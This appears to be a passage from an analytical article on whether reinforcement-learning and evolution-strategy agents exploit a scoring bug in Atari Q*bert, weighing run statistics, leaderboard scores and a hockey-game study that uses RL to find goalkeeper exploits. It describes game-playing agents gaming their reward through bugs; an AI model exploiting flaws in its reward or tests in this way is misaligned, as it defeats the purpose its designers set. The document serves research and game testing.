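|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 30% | 8 |
| 1 in 10 | 73% | 29 |
| 1 in 18 | 84% | 53 |
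| 1 in 100 | 97% | 299 |

If each run had a one in ten chance of finding the bug, three runs would most likely all fail. At the usual 95% level, one success in three runs is compatible with any chance between 0.8% and 91%, and no success in three with any chance from zero to 71%. These ranges mostly overlap.

The row for one in 18 shows the rate at which canonical ES may have found the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained it on Q\*bert 18 times, with three runs for each of six numbers of parents. They chose 50 parents after comparing the results, and their table of scores covers only the three runs with that value. The other 15 runs appear as points in a chart, and the text describes one agent that makes the pyramid blink. If no other run found the bug, canonical ES found it in one of 18 runs, which is close to the upper limit for A3C.

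A run can also find the bug without anyone noticing. Suppose a trained agent triggers it from only one of the 31 possible starting delays. There is a 37% chance that none of 30 evaluation games would start with that delay, and the agent's score would then look like ordinary play.

A fair comparison takes many more runs. An experimenter needs roughly 50 runs of each algorithm to tell a one-in-three chance from a one-in-ten chance by the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). One canonical ES run used 4,000 hours of processor time, so 50 would take 200,000 hours. For DQN's successors, Toromanoff and colleagues report that training one agent on one game takes about a week on a graphics processor, so 50 runs would take almost a year. They had the computing time for only a single run on most of their 61 games.

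### Whether evolution found it again

A successful repetition would help to show that the first discovery was not a fluke. The obvious place to look is *An Evolution Strategy with Progressive Episode Lengths for Playing Games*, a 2019 paper from the same university by Fuks, Awad and colleagues, again including Hutter. They trained canonical ES with the same network, the same number of parents (50) and almost the same number of offspring. Their nine games included seven of the eight from the earlier set, but not Q\*bert.

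Their results therefore neither repeat the discovery nor count as a failure to repeat it, but they show how much luck matters in other games. After ten hours, five canonical ES runs that differed only in their random numbers scored between 15 and 117 points in Breakout, between 0 and 21 in Pong, and between 1,372 and 6,373 in Alien. When ordinary skill varies that much, it isn't surprising that only some runs would find a rare bug.

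The paper's new method might make such a bug harder to find. It first trains the agent on games limited to half the average length of a game of random play, and later doubles the limit several times, so that the agent can try many more policies in the same time. After ten hours, it did better than plain canonical ES in seven of the nine games, but not in Space Invaders. After two hours of training on short games of Space Invaders, the agents had never encountered the mother ship, which appears late and is worth many points, and they scored less than agents that played full games.

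The blinking pyramid also comes late, because the agent has to complete a pyramid first. An agent trained this way on Q\*bert could not benefit from the bug until the time limit had grown. By then its behavior would already be settled, but it would also have tried more policies. Fuks and colleagues did not test either possibility.

The GitHub user liorfuks provides a policy in the code collection *meta_pop* that performs the Q\*bert bug, and tells users to rerun the program until the bug appears. The bug appeared in eight of 30 games, exactly the figure from 2018, and the page links to the same video, so this is almost certainly the original network. Running it can confirm what Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported about the network, but it isn't a second discovery of the bug because the network comes from the same training run.

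OpenAI ES also has few published runs on Q\*bert. Salimans and colleagues reported a score from a single run, as Fuks and colleagues point out, and Conti and colleagues gave only the median of their five runs. With the three runs from 2018, that makes nine runs, only four of which have individually published scores.

For the Deep GA there is less still, because the 13 games in the two Uber studies do not include Q\*bert.

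### Half a million points without evolution

The claim that deep reinforcement learning missed the bug looks even weaker given the scores of later algorithms. Leaderboards list Q\*bert scores of 572,510 points for QR-DQN, 580,328 for Agent57, 408,850 for R2D2 and 351,200 for IMPALA. QR-DQN, Agent57 and R2D2 belong to DQN's family, while IMPALA uses policy gradients. QR-DQN predicts a range of possible future rewards instead of one average, R2D2 adds memory and gathers experience from many copies of the game, and Agent57 builds on R2D2.

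All four figures are higher than 263,242, the average score of the evolved agent that found the bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that the bugs allowed canonical ES to reach "unprecedented high scores". That may be right for a single game, but QR-DQN dates from 2017, the year before their paper, so a relative of DQN may already have had a higher average.

Toromanoff and colleagues say that most recent work stops a game after 30 minutes. The next table shows what each of three explanations for such a high score would require within that limit. The last column assumes that each successful game yields 981,000 points and every other game 15,000.

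| Algorithm | Ordinary play: one round every | Jump with Coily: one fall every | Blinking pyramid: share of games |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 11.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 58% |
| Agent57 | 11.2 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 59% |
| R2D2 | 16.0 seconds | 2.2 seconds | 41% |
| IMPALA | 18.6 seconds | 2.6 seconds | 35% |

The jump with Coily is the least plausible of the three. After each fall, a new Coily has to hatch and catch up with the character, which can hardly happen every two seconds. An agent could combine the jump with something else, but it could not earn most of its points from the jump.

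Ordinary play would have to be extremely fast. A round takes at least 21 landings, and at least 42 in the levels where each cube needs two. QR-DQN's pace would require almost four landings a second for half an hour, with no time allowed for the change between rounds. Points for Coily and Sam would lower the required pace somewhat, though catching them also takes time. IMPALA's pace is slower but still allows less than half a second per landing in the harder levels.

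The blinking pyramid would fit these averages easily, which makes it a reasonable suspicion. It is not more than that, for several reasons.

The Q\*bert games may have had a different time limit. Toromanoff and colleagues found that a published Atlantis score of 2,311,815 was almost certainly wrong, because no agent could reach it in 30 minutes, and that another paper had made the same mistake before correcting it. If some of the Q\*bert games lasted longer than 30 minutes, it is much easier to believe that the scores came from ordinary play.

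The cartridge also has other sources of endless points, and an agent could have used one of those or one that nobody has described.

An average score doesn't show what happened in individual games. QR-DQN may have earned its average of about 570,000 points by scoring about that much in every game, in which case it was probably doing something reliable. It could also have scored 981,000 in 58% of its games and 15,000 in the rest by relying on a trick that sometimes failed. The standard deviation would be close to zero in the first case and about 477,000 in the second, but leaderboards omit it. The usual measures of progress don't help either. *Rainbow* (2017), for example, judges algorithms by learning speed and final score.

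An exploit can also produce a modest score, because the counter seems to restart at one million. If the canonical agent's steps were decisions, it would have reached about 1,059,000 points in 30 minutes at its average rate, which the software might have recorded as roughly 59,000. That is a very good score for a player who completes rounds normally, so nobody would suspect a bug.

Machado and colleagues credited Ziyu Wang for their 2017 remark about bugs in Q\*bert. Wang was the lead author of the paper on dueling networks, an improved version of DQN. If he was talking about agents of that kind, a variant of DQN had exploited some Q\*bert bug before canonical ES did.

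### Twenty runs that found two tricks

Even many failed runs would not prove that an algorithm cannot find an exploit. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, ran into this problem while testing an ice hockey game at Electronic Arts. Human testers spend hours looking for overly easy ways to beat the computer-controlled goalkeeper, and the team wanted reinforcement learning to do some of this work.

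They trained an attacker against the goalkeeper in a development version of NHL 26. The attacker earned a reward for each goal, with smaller rewards for moving the puck towards the net and for taking promising shots. They let it act only every five frames and smoothed its stick movements, so that a human player could copy whatever it learned. They used Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that rewards varied behaviour during training and is therefore less likely than most to settle on the first thing that works.

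In 20 independent training runs, it learned two ways to score. Nine runs ended with a snapshot from the left of the goal and 11 with a backhand from the right.

The team then changed the reward. After each run, they recorded the type of shot the agent used and its average position when shooting. The next agent got no reward for scoring with the same type of shot from within two metres of that position. Ten successive runs produced ten different strategies, including the original two. A longer sequence of 30 runs produced 19 that scored at least 10% of the time, though only three came from the last 11 runs.

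When the developers first saw the results, they recognised six strategies as exploits that human testers had already found. The 20 ordinary runs used the same algorithm, game and kind of network as the runs that succeeded, but they settled on only two patterns, so they missed at least four of the six. Anyone who had seen only those 20 runs would have concluded that reinforcement learning could not find the other exploits.

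The two sequences did not find all the same strategies either. Fuchs and colleagues warn that if a developer repairs an exploit and a new search fails to find it, the repair may still have failed, so human testers have to try the old exploit by hand. Likewise, if one DQN run plays Q\*bert normally, the next run might not.

The comparison is limited because the two favourite hockey shots worked about equally well, so the algorithm had little incentive to switch from one to the other. In Q\*bert, the blinking pyramid is worth more than 50 times as much as a good ordinary game, and even with clipped rewards it gives more reward than normal play. An agent that triggered it several times would have a strong incentive to keep doing so. If DQN or A3C did miss the bug, they more likely had trouble triggering it at all. A change of reward like the one in the hockey game could help with that by removing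 the reward for ordinary rounds once an agent has learned to complete them.
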